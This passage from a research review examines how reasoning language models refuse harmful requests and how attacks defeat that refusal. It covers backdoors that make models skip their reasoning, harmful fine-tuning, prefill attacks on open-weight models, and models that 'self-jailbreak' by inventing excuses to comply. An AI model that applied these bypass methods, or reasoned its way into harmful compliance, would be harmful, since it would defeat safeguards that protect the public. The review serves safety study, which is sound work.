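The second and last rows separate the two factors in the chain rule. With the original trace held fixed, the intervention could act only through the answer factor, and it reversed at most 43% of refusals. When the researchers reused the altered trace and left the activations alone, only the trace factor changed, and this reversed 48% of refusals. If the two routes worked independently, using both should reverse about 68% (1 − 0.61 × 0.52 = 0.68). The measured 94% suggests that the two routes reinforce each other.

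The 70% result without a trace seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that an empty trace made the same model much safer, but the two experiments used different requests. Yang, Meier and colleagues used only requests that the model refused after reasoning, and removing a trace that supports refusal makes the intervention more effective. Jiang and colleagues included many requests where the trace led to compliance, and removing such a trace makes the model safer.

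This is a small study of one model, and the steering results come from the layers where the intervention worked best. The safety classifier's labels differed from human labels on 14% of the 50 replies the researchers checked, so the gap between 43% and 48% is too small to rely on, though the gaps between 43%, 70% and 94% are harder to dismiss.

Qwen3-14B presumably wrote new traces while the direction was missing. If so, the rise from 11% to 91% that Zhao and colleagues report combines both routes, as the 94% does here, and is not clear evidence for a single signal.

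Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found another reason to doubt that refusal is a separate, simple mechanism. Removing a refusal direction raised harmful compliance in all four reasoning models they tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5–30% of their original value. The direction seems to carry information that the models need for other tasks.

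This fits the finding by Yan, Xu and colleagues in *When Thinking Backfires* (2026) that activations for reasoning and safety become more entangled during training. They also report that some attention heads help the model refuse by shifting attention away from the reasoning trace. Conversely, Zhao and colleagues found that refusal weakened as attention moved away from the harmful request.

### Signs of an early decision

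Ri and colleagues tested whether a model's decision to refuse could be detected before it had written any visible reasoning. They trained a linear probe to predict from the activation of the trace's first token whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one reply that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe scored the refusal higher 84–95% of the time, depending on the model and the type of prompt. A similar classifier that used only the text of the first token did little better than chance, so the information was in the activation rather than the word. This information appeared suddenly near the end of the prompt.

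A probe can predict a decision before the model has made it. This probe also misclassified about 12–24% of replies, with refusals and compliant answers weighted equally, so the trace may still affect whether the model refuses.

The agreement among answers that Ri and colleagues sampled after the first fifth of a trace also suggests an early decision, but this measure can miss a later reversal. If all eight answers refused after the first fifth and all eight complied after the full trace, agreement would be perfect at both points. Such reversals are probably uncommon, since few verdicts changed when the researchers switched thinking on.

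The researchers also checked whether apparent changes of mind in the trace affected the answer. Three language models labelled each sentence as neutral or as leaning towards refusal or compliance. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. The researchers cut each of these traces before and after the switch and sampled 100 answers from each point. In 71–92% of cases, the switch made no statistically significant difference to the share of refusals. About three-quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of answers already agreed. A passage that looks like deliberation can therefore have almost no chance of changing the model's answer.

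The switches that had a significant effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction their wording suggested. Reasoning can therefore change the decision, though it seldom does in these models.

Yamaguchi and colleagues give the trace a larger role. For each of 2,446 prompts, they had the model write five traces and then five answers from each trace. They scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.045 across all the answers to a prompt to 0.003 across answers that shared a trace, so the outcome was almost certain once the trace was fixed. In the other three models, the standard deviation fell by 38–49%. Part of that drop may be an artefact of sample size, since five scores tend to vary less than 25 from the same source, but sample size can't explain the drop in GPT-OSS-20B.

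They next chose prompts where different traces led to opposite outcomes, and had the model rewrite its trace starting from each successive sentence. The opening sentence often determined the outcome for DeepSeek's 8B model. For one request, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 attempts each. The same openings scored 1.00 and 0.13 on DeepSeek's 7B model, which had learned to reason from the same larger model as the 8B. The outcome became fixed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

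That seems to conflict with Ri and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-20B, but the two studies used different prompts. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, many of which probably had an obvious outcome. Yamaguchi and colleagues kept only prompts where the model could either refuse or comply, so reasoning had the most room to affect the outcome. We can't infer from either result how the model would behave on the other study's prompts.

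### Signs of a late change

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, located the problem at the other end of the trace. They trained a probe to distinguish refused harmful requests from ordinary conversations, then applied it to every token up to the end of the reasoning. The probe works much like the refusal component. It projects the activation onto a learned direction, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability, called the refusal score:

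refusal score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

In models with poor safety training, the score rose gradually, stayed high for most of the trace, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, around the closing delimiter. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. They interpret it as the model recognising the harm and intending to refuse, but losing that intention just before it answers.

The probe's high score may reflect harmful subject matter rather than an upcoming refusal. The refused examples in its training data were all harmful requests, and the other examples were ordinary chat, so the probe could do well by detecting harmful subject matter alone. If so, the plateau shows only that the model detects harmful content.

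The formula can also hide gradual changes. If w · h + b falls from 8 to 4, the refusal score drops only from 99.97% to 98.2%, but if it falls by another 4, the score drops to 50%. A long plateau near 100% could therefore hide some of the slow dilution that Zhao and colleagues measured. That dilution couldn't explain the whole cliff, because the cliff happens within a few tokens.

Yin and colleagues have causal evidence that the end of the trace matters. They found a small set of attention heads that lowered the refusal score at the closing tokens. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the harmful-compliance rate below 10%, compared with 19–38% for the unmodified DeepSeek 7B and 8B models. Disabling too many heads can make a model produce broken text, which a judge may count as harmless, so damage to the model could account for some of the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that removing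 heads may harm other abilities too.

### Can both findings be true?

The studies used different models and measured different things.

| Study | Models | Measurement | When the outcome takes shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ri and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B | Prediction of the final answer, and answers from shortened traces | Mostly before or during the first fifth of the trace |
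| Yamaguchi and colleagues | DeepSeek's 8B model, GPT-OSS-20B | Outcomes when the model rewrites the rest of its trace | Often the first sentence in DeepSeek's model, gradually in GPT-OSS-20B |
| Yin and colleagues | Ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek's 7B and 8B | Refusal score at every token | A sharp drop at the end in poorly aligned models |

The choice of models explains some of the conflict. Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, and Ri and colleagues' four models include Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-8B. Yin and colleagues found the clearest cliff in models such as DeepSeek's, which Ri and colleagues did not test.

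Both patterns could occur in one model, because an early probe predicts where the trace will end up, while Yin and colleagues' score tracks something closer to the model's current state. A model could be on course to comply from its first sentence and still register the harm until the last few tokens. DeepSeek's 8B model may do this, since its opening sentence often settled the outcome in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments and it also showed the cliff.

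Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the activations were for traces that ended in refusal and traces that ended in compliance, relative to the variation within each group. The result fits this account: the separation was large at the first token, shrank in the middle of the trace and grew again at the end. Yin and colleagues' curve has the opposite shape, high in the middle and low at the end, but it measures a level rather than a difference between groups.

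In an invented example, the refusal score halfway through averages 0.90 for traces that will end in refusal and 0.85 for traces that will end in compliance. At the end, the averages are 0.90 and 0.30. With equal numbers of each, the overall average falls from about 0.88 to 0.60, which looks like a cliff. The gap between the groups grows from 0.05 to 0.60, which resembles the second half of Ri and colleagues' curve. Ri and colleagues' models may have no cliff, however. Running both measurements on the same traces from DeepSeek's 8B model would show whether the cliff appears mainly after openings that lead to compliance.

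Even if the two patterns can coexist, the findings disagree about how much the later part of the trace matters. When Yin and colleagues cut traces short in DeepSeek's 7B and 8B models, the cliff became smaller and the models refused more often, so the later part must have been pushing some answers towards compliance. In Ri and colleagues' models, most of the trace after the first fifth made little difference. An attack or a defence that acts late in the reasoning may therefore work on one group of models and have almost no effect on the other.

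## Attacks that change the weights, and how they compare

Attacks through the input depend on finding a weakness the model already has, which can differ between models. An attacker who can train the model can create a weakness instead, usually by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples.

### How a backdoor makes a model skip its reasoning

*BoT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses fine-tuning to plant a backdoor whose trigger makes a model skip its reasoning trace. It is the first version of *To Think or Not to Think*, and a later version added the suffix attack on thought delimiters.

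The researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. A clean example pairs a question with a full reasoning trace and an answer. A poisoned example adds the trigger to the question and leaves out the trace. If x is a question, t the trigger and θ the model's weights, training minimises

L(θ) = −Σ log p(trace, answer | x; θ) − Σ log p(empty trace, answer | x + t; θ)

where the first sum runs over the clean examples and the second over the poisoned ones. Poisoned examples alone could teach the model to skip its reasoning every time. To make both sums small, the model has to respond to what separates the two groups, which is the trigger. The mixture matters in practice too: a larger share of poisoned examples raised the skip rate but also made models reason less often on clean inputs.

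The backdoor adjusts the weights so that a chosen string works, while the suffix attack solves almost the same problem by leaving the weights fixed and searching for a string. The backdoor's trigger can therefore be an ordinary phrase, whereas the suffixes are nonsense. The trigger should also work only on copies of the model with the altered weights.

The researchers also planted the backdoor with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one marked as better. The better reply contained reasoning if the question was clean, but not if it included the trigger.

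### What the two versions found

In the first version, Zhu and colleagues trained each of five models on 200 poisoned examples. With the trigger, the models skipped their reasoning 93–98% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 97–100% after DPO. Without the trigger, they reasoned on at least 96% of inputs.

The later version covered eight models and used 400 training examples, 40% of them poisoned. Zhu and colleagues measured skip rates of 98–100% on MATH-500 and 90–100% on AIME after supervised fine-tuning. The models again reasoned on at least 96% of clean inputs. In the first version, larger models seemed to resist the backdoor better, with the skip rate falling from 97.7% for DeepSeek's 7B model to 92.9% for the 32B. That gap nearly disappeared in the later version, where the 7B model reached 100% and the 32B 99.8%.

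The versions differ more on how much damage the backdoor does. In the first, the trigger cut the accuracy of DeepSeek's 7B model on MATH-500 from 93% to 25%. In the later one, the same model lost 28% of its usual accuracy, which would leave it at about 67%.

The training examples probably explain most of this gap. In the first version, the 7B model's replies to triggered inputs averaged only 18 tokens. In the later version, its replies on MATH-500 still averaged nearly 400. The later version used a different collection of examples for every model except Marco-o1. Marco-o1 lost 77% of its accuracy on MATH-500, while the other seven models lost 22–34%. It lost only 40% under the suffix attack, so it doesn't depend unusually heavily on its reasoning trace. The backdoor seems to teach a model a style of answering as well as to skip its reasoning. The 7B model trained with DPO in the first version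 fits this explanation less well, because it averaged 197 tokens per triggered reply and was no more accurate.

Zhu and colleagues concluded in the first version that skipping the reasoning reduces accuracy more on harder problems. When they sorted mathematics problems into four levels, the 7B model lost 3% of its accuracy on the easiest level and 83% on the hardest. But its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 94% to 15%, a larger relative loss than on AIME, where it fell from 53% to 17%. Difficulty matters less when a model shows no working, as was also the case with QwQ-32B's bare answers.

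### Backdoors that leave a trace in place

Other backdoors change the reasoning without removing it. *BadReasoner* (2025) describes one that makes the trace much longer, so that the victim pays for wasted computation, and aims to keep the answer as accurate as before. In *MirageBackdoor* (2026), the trigger leaves a natural-looking trace but steers the model to a wrong answer the attacker chose. The backdoor in *Unreal Thinking* (2026) alters both the trace and the answer, and comes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people can attach to a model.

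The backdoor in *MirageBackdoor* changes the probability of the answer given the prompt and the reasoning trace, so a monitor that reads only the trace would miss it.

*Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning backdoors, points out that skipping the reasoning also defeats defences that inspect the trace, because it leaves nothing to inspect. But an empty trace is easy to notice if the model normally writes thousands of tokens before answering.

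The survey uses "backdoor" more broadly than most security research does. For example, it counts the suffix attack as a backdoor, even though that attack doesn't retrain the model.

### The same model under both kinds of attack

The later version of the study lets readers compare the backdoor with the suffix attacks on the same model and problems. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-32B on MATH-500, where its normal accuracy is 96.6%. The accuracies under attack are calculated from the relative losses that Zhu and colleagues report.

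| Attack | What the attacker needs | Skip rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned backdoor | Control over training | 99.8% | 70% |
| Separate suffix for each question | The model's weights | 94.2% | 71% |
| One suffix reused on 490 questions | The model's weights | 91.6% | Not reported |
| Suffix built on the 7B and 14B models | Related models | 83.2% | 65% |
| Suffix built on the 1.5B and 7B models | Related models | 75.2% | 69% |

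Over 500 problems, the backdoor would fail once and the separate suffixes 29 times. The transferred suffixes would fail 84 and 124 times. Reusing a suffix lowers the success rate slightly, from 94.2% to 91.6%. This 2.6-point drop is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be chance. Losing access to the target's weights lowers the success rate much more.

A higher skip rate didn't mean a larger loss of accuracy. The transferred suffixes made the model skip its reasoning least often but left it slightly less accurate than the backdoor did. As with Open-R1-7B, the nonsense in the questions or the backdoor's training could explain the difference.

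Asking this model not to reason had no effect. In a separate test of 1,000 prompts in the first version, DeepSeek's 7B, 14B and 32B models and QwQ skipped their reasoning 0% of the time after a plain request to answer without thinking. Marco-o1 skipped it 56% of the time, so a backdoor gives an attacker less extra control over that model.

### What each kind of attack costs

The skip rates favour the backdoor, but they leave out what the attacker has to do beforehand.

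| | Fine-tuned backdoor | Adversarial suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Control over training, or over data that someone else trains on | Weights of the target or a close relative |
| Preparation | 5–46 minutes of training for the 1.5B and 7B models | About 7 minutes for a reusable suffix on the 1.5B model |
| Cost per use | Adding the trigger | Adding a reusable suffix, or a new search of about 30 seconds on the 1.5B model |
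| Reliability on the 32B model | 99.8% | 75–94% |
| Reach to closed models | Needs a fine-tuning service or poisoned training data | Needs a suffix that transfers |
| Traces left behind | Altered weights, and a trigger that can look ordinary | A string of nonsense in the input |
| Who can fix the flaw | Whoever runs the model, by going back to a clean copy | The developer, by retraining, though whoever runs the model can filter inputs |

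The fastest fine-tuning run on the 1.5B model took 5 minutes, about as long as ten separate suffix searches. An attacker with many questions would therefore do better with a backdoor or a reusable suffix than with a separate search for each one. Both take about the same computing time to prepare, so that is unlikely to decide between them, and access is the harder requirement to meet.

*MirageBackdoor* describes a scenario in which an attacker alters an open-weight model and publishes it as a high-quality release. People who download it have no access to the training data or logs that might reveal the change. Zhu and colleagues also raise the possibility of backdoored models that are presented as improved versions of popular ones.

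Someone still has to put the trigger into the input. If the trigger is a natural phrase, users might include it by accident, and the model would occasionally give them poor answers for no visible reason. A nonsense suffix would almost certainly appear in a prompt only if someone put it there deliberately.

The repair in the last row of the table assumes that someone has noticed the backdoor. A scanner built to find backdoored models didn't detect this one, and further training on 50 clean examples didn't remove it. Restoring the original weights would remove it, but that doesn't help against suffixes, which work on the original weights.

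Neither kind of attack has been shown to work on closed reasoning models. The first version did not test o1 because no service offered fine-tuning of closed reasoning models at the time, and the suffixes have transferred only within the DeepSeek family.

### Fine-tuning attacks and harmful requests

Zhu and colleagues scored their backdoors on mathematics and programming, so their results can't be used to compare harmful compliance. Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025), in *The dark deep side of DeepSeek*, fine-tuned DeepSeek's 8B model on harmful examples and then gave it 100 harmful requests. Its compliance rate rose from 2% to 96%. The same training raised the rate for Mistral-7B, an ordinary language model, from 8% to 78%.

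This doesn't show that reasoning makes a model easier to corrupt. Xu and colleagues read the replies and attribute Mistral-7B's lower rate mainly to replies with little relevance to the request, so the model seems to have been less capable rather than more resistant. The reasoning model's starting rate of 2% also looks low, since Jiang and colleagues rated only 47% of the same model's replies to StrongREJECT as safe. Jiang and colleagues used different requests and a judge that also read the reasoning trace, so both figures could be right, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the baseline.

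Fine-tuning changed the traces as well as the answers. The original 8B model usually recognised the harm in its first few steps or corrected itself later, so its reasoning supported refusal. After the attack, it rarely considered safety, and when it did, later steps overrode the concern. Its reasoning now helped it produce detailed answers. In some traces, it took on a professional role, such as a biomedical researcher, and reasoned as an expert would.

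Later attacks use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own harmful replies instead of giving it examples to copy. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) reached an average harmful-compliance rate of 96% on five Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, significantly outperforming ordinary harmful fine-tuning. The models also kept their general abilities, which matters because a model that can no longer reason or write code is much less dangerous in complex tasks, even if it never refuses (*Token Buncher*, 2025).

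*GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich et al., 2026) tested a related method on fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Microsoft (2026) reports that the method reliably removed safety training from all fifteen with very little training data. The models included GPT-OSS-20B, three DeepSeek reasoning models and two from Mistral's Ministral series. OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about safety rules, so this training evidently doesn't protect a model from someone who can change its weights.

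In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, trying many settings for each. They kept the most harmful result that lowered a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores replies from 0 to 1 based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing the reply is. Every model scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack.

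The limit on how much ability a model can lose makes these scores more meaningful. Without it, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced one whose general score fell from 59% to 18%. A model that weak might agree to every request and still be of little use to a criminal.

Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests. Under a harmful fine-tuning attack, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Hossain and colleagues always report the worst case their search found, so the scores reflect what a persistent attacker with full access could achieve, not the result of an average attempt.

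### Prompts and fine-tuning on the same models

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) come closest to directly comparing how the two kinds of attack perform on harmful requests. They fine-tuned models to be especially susceptible to particular jailbreaks, and also tried several strong jailbreak prompts without fine-tuning. On the StrongREJECT scale, the prompts alone scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.8 or more.

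These scores reflect both how often a model complies and how good its answers are. A model could score 0.5 by refusing half the requests and answering the rest perfectly, or by giving a mediocre answer to every one. Part of the advantage of fine-tuning may therefore be better answers rather than fewer refusals. Murphy and colleagues cite earlier evidence that jailbreak prompts often make replies worse, whereas most of the OpenAI models they fine-tuned kept their scores on a general knowledge test.

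The comparison also gives little evidence about reasoning traces. The closed models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which are not reasoning models, and the researchers ran Qwen3-8B with thinking off. They found that jailbreaks that worked better as prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning, but they caution that they have few data points. If this link holds for reasoning models, developers could use prompt tests, which need little compute, to find the fine-tuning attacks that most need attention.

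Unlike the reasoning backdoors, these attacks have been used on closed models. Murphy and colleagues carried them out through the fine-tuning services for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, at an average cost of about $50 per job. Some of these services screen the training data, but screening for harmful content can miss an attack like the one in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), whose training data contains no harmful requests or answers. The attack trains the model to prefer helpful answers over refusals, and the preference carries over to harmful requests.

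*TamperBench* includes another partial comparison. One of its attacks alters the model's internal representation of the input without changing the weights. On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it raised harmfulness much less than the attacks that changed the weights. However, an attacker can't carry it out by typing a prompt, so it doesn't represent attacks that use suffixes or forged reasoning. The main results also don't separate thinking from non-thinking mode in the Qwen3 models.

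Harmful-compliance rates from separate studies can't show which kind of attack is stronger. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, which works through the prompt alone, succeeded about as often as the fine-tuning attacks by Xu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, but the studies used different models, requests and judges. Because the rates are all close to 100%, even a test that kept these the same might not reveal a difference between the attacks unless it also graded the quality of the answers.

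Fine-tuning attacks and prompt attacks differ in the effort they take. A model fine-tuned to comply will answer a plainly worded request from anyone who uses that copy. An attacker who relies on prompts has to disguise each request, and the developer may block the method at any time.

Some attacks combine the two approaches. *BrainwashedLLM* (2026) describes training a weak model to write reasoning without refusals, then giving that reasoning to a stronger model whose weights stay the same. The attacker only needs to train a model they already control. For the stronger model, this is an inserted-text attack.

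### Harmless training can also weaken refusal

Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data, with no attacker involved, also made models more harmful, though less so than malicious fine-tuning. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied safety-trained models that developers had further trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. The models complied with fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's harmful requests before this further training and 60–95% afterwards. The increase appeared in models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and after supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. The exact rates depend partly on the set-up, which limited thinking to 500 tokens and used a low threshold on a five-point scale of harm.

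Yong and Bach call one cause self-jailbreaking. Without encouragement from the user, a model produces reasoning that justifies complying, for example by assuming that the user is a security professional or that the question is hypothetical. They searched the training data of one affected model, s1.1, for phrases typical of this behaviour and found none.

In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the trace included a correct statement that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the same requests, the models labelled 95–99% of them unsafe, so an inability to identify harmful requests doesn't explain the failures.

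Yong and Bach tested the effect of self-jailbreaking sentences in 102 cases from s1.1-7B. They had the model rewrite each self-jailbreaking sentence until a GPT-5 judge no longer classified it as one, and left everything before it unchanged. The original sentences moved the model's activations by 3.1 units towards compliance and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed each measure by 0.2 or less. Pushing the activations back towards perceived harm made the model refuse again.

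This is good evidence that the sentences change the model's internal state, but weaker evidence that they determine the answer. Across the models, only 20–60% of the harmful replies had a self-jailbreaking sentence in their traces. Even in those replies, the sentence may have justified a decision the model would have reached anyway. Ri and colleagues found that most apparent changes of mind in a trace made no significant difference to the refusal rate.

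Yong and Bach suggest that self-jailbreaking explains why an empty trace made DeepSeek's models so much safer in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but it can explain only part of the effect. The empty trace cut the 32B model's share of unsafe replies from about 50% to 0.3%. If self-jailbreaking caused 60% of the unsafe replies, preventing it would still leave about 20% of all replies unsafe. Some of the drop also occurred because Jiang and colleagues' judge counted unsafe traces as well as unsafe replies.

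Yong and Bach restored refusal in s1.1-7B by retraining it with as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning added to its original 1,000 training examples. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe replies still had self-jailbreaking in their reasoning traces, meaning the model made excuses for the user and then refused anyway. The safety examples had made it less inclined to comply overall, which seems to matter more than whether an excuse appears.

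These findings complicate every measurement of an attack on a reasoning model. An attack that reaches 95% compliance adds 35 points if the model already complies with 60% of plainly worded harmful requests, but adds nothing if the model already complies with 95% of them.

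## Tests of released models

Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit institute, made them directly. When the researchers prefilled the start of its reply, it complied up to 99.4% of the time, as Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. The same short prefill worked for requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

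The researchers describe writing the opening of the model's answer, but these two rates don't establish what happened to its reasoning. The inserted text could have followed an empty trace or one the model wrote as usual. If "answer" means the whole reply, the text could also have gone into the trace itself. Any of these could produce a compliance rate of 99.4%, so the result is strong evidence about prefilling but not about skipped reasoning.

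### What prefilling does to the trace

An earlier FAR.AI study, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), separates some of these cases. It tested 50 models on 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It used five versions of each of 23 kinds of opening, for 115 attempts per request. An attempt succeeded only if two judge models both rated the reply as seriously harmful.

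With 115 attempts at each request, the researchers got harmful help from most of the large recent models on nearly every request. The most resistant model, Qwen3-Next Thinking, gave harmful help on 75% of requests. Repeated asking alone explains some of this. An updated DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help on 83% of requests when the researchers asked 115 times without any prefilling.

The results for GPT-OSS-120B depended heavily on what the researchers did to its trace.

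| Change to the model's turn | Harmful-compliance rate | Accuracy lost on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| General openings written into the trace | 25% over 115 attempts | Not tested |
| An opening tailored to the model, written into the trace | 92% | 5 points |
| Trace emptied, general openings written into the answer | 92% for the best kind, at least 99% over 115 attempts | 10–54 points for almost all kinds |

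The rise from 25% to 99% doesn't isolate how much the trace protects this model, because the researchers both emptied the trace and moved the prefilled text to the start of the answer. A run with an empty trace and no prefilled text in the answer would show how much each change contributed. An attacker also doesn't have to remove the trace to defeat the model. The tailored opening did as well as the best kind of opening with an empty trace, and it produced longer harmful replies, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 across the general openings.

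Success rates over 115 attempts also need care, because so many tries can make a rare success look common. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 3.9% chance per attempt would produce a 99% success rate, and a 0.25% chance would produce a 25% rate. Real attempts differ in quality, and the best kind of opening reached 92% in five attempts, which would take a chance of about 40% per attempt.

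DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models failed differently. When the researchers wrote text into these models' reasoning traces, successful attacks typically produced harmful instructions inside the trace, often followed by a refusal in the answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these as successes, which is reasonable for open-weight models because whoever runs the model can read its trace. However, a judge given only the answers would have scored many of them as refusals.

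Attempts to skip the reasoning did not always work. Newer Qwen3 models mostly still reasoned when a closing delimiter was placed before the prefilled text. QwQ-32B similarly kept reasoning after an inserted statement that its thinking was finished.

The results for Qwen3-Next Thinking are cleaner evidence that reasoning can protect a model. When researchers inserted a tailored opening into its reasoning trace, the model gave harmful help on 54.8% of requests. When they also ended the trace soon after that opening, the rate rose to 83.8%. The inserted text was the same in both cases, so the reasoning that normally followed it must have prevented some of the harm. This fits the earlier evidence that models can recover from insertions if they can keep reasoning.

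The study also compared prefilling with abliteration, which edits a model's weights to remove the refusal direction. The abliterated GPT-OSS-120B complied with 98% of requests, about as many as the original did when prefilled with an empty trace. GPT-5.2 compared the most harmful replies from each and chose the prefilled model's 87% of the time. For the two Qwen3-Next models, it chose the abliterated version's 86% and 92% of the time. The researchers selected the most harmful of five replies from each abliterated model, but of up to 115 from each prefilled one. This larger pool may have helped prefilling on GPT-OSS-120B, and it makes the Qwen3-Next result more convincing because prefilling did worse there despite the advantage.

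Most of the requests called for factual knowledge rather than difficult reasoning, so an attacker lost little by emptying the reasoning trace. The large drop on MATH-500 suggests that the attack would produce worse answers to technical problems that the model has to work out.

A model that resists one set of attacks can still fail against another. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 models with 56 jailbreak techniques and four attacks on the chain of thought. It ranked GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B as the three safest and attributed their safety to their reasoning. But when Struppek and colleagues emptied the models' reasoning traces and prefilled their answers, both GPT-OSS models gave harmful help on at least 99% of requests.

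### An old jailbreak on a new model

Attackers don't always need to prefill anything. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model. The model refused every direct harmful request, but three attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every area tested.

The most successful attack also took the least effort, about 15 minutes. It reused, unchanged, a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and worked every time through the user's message alone. A second attack also used the system message, which normally carries a developer's instructions. It took 45 minutes to develop and succeeded 99.6% of the time. Prefilling had the same success rate but took 150 minutes.

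The first two attacks put nothing in the model's turn, so they didn't empty the trace directly, though they could have led the model to write a shorter one. Under attack, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. GPT-OSS-120B lost much more when its trace was empty, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro may still have been reasoning, but this is a guess without a skip rate or the traces themselves.

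The researchers ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's official interface, which lets users prefill replies. DeepSeek could change that interface or filter its traffic, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. The old jailbreak will keep working on those copies unless whoever runs them adds a defence.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, and found that its safeguards allow it to help an agent develop cyber exploits, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An attacker may not need a jailbreak for that kind of task. But the model was less capable than its strongest competitors. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. This difference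 affects how much harm a compliant model can do, but a compliance rate does not measure it.

### From H-CoT to hidden traces

A company that keeps a model's weights private can also decide which parts of the reply users see and write. That control would have hampered *H-CoT*, an attack that Kuo, Zhang and colleagues published in February 2025. They took reasoning that models had displayed, altered it, and put it back into the request. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey later revised to cover the attack, reports that refusal rates fell from 98% to below 2% across models that included OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The altered text may have worked because of role confusion, a model's tendency to identify reasoning by its style rather than its tags.

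H-CoT's result is now mainly of historical interest, because companies have replaced the models it tested and changed what users can access. Hiding the raw reasoning trace leaves attackers without that text to copy and alter, but they can still have another model write an imitation, as Ye and colleagues did.

Limits on prefilling close a second route. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer who said that the company had no plans to allow prefilling, even though it would be useful to developers. DeepSeek's interface does allow it.

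Neither measure stops attacks sent in an ordinary message. Later in 2025, Zhao and colleagues reported high success rates on commercial models with attacks that did not require writing any part of the model's turn.

### Closed models in 2026

FAR.AI also compared four closed models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), using the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works reliably across many requests. The testers found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak, and the costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. Keeping a model's weights private evidently isn't enough to make it hard to jailbreak.

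In the same month, researchers at the networking company Cisco reported that they had got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that success rates reached 88% and that no model resisted completely. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because a model may provide such information in some conversations even if nobody has found a low-effort jailbreak that works reliably on it.

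More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, a company that tests models with both single messages and longer conversations. The tracker gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, that chance is 1.4% on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%.

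Small differences in these rates matter to a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker seeking chemical weapons help would need about 50 attempts to have an even chance of jailbreaking GPT-6.2 Astra, and about 12 for Gemini 4 Neon.

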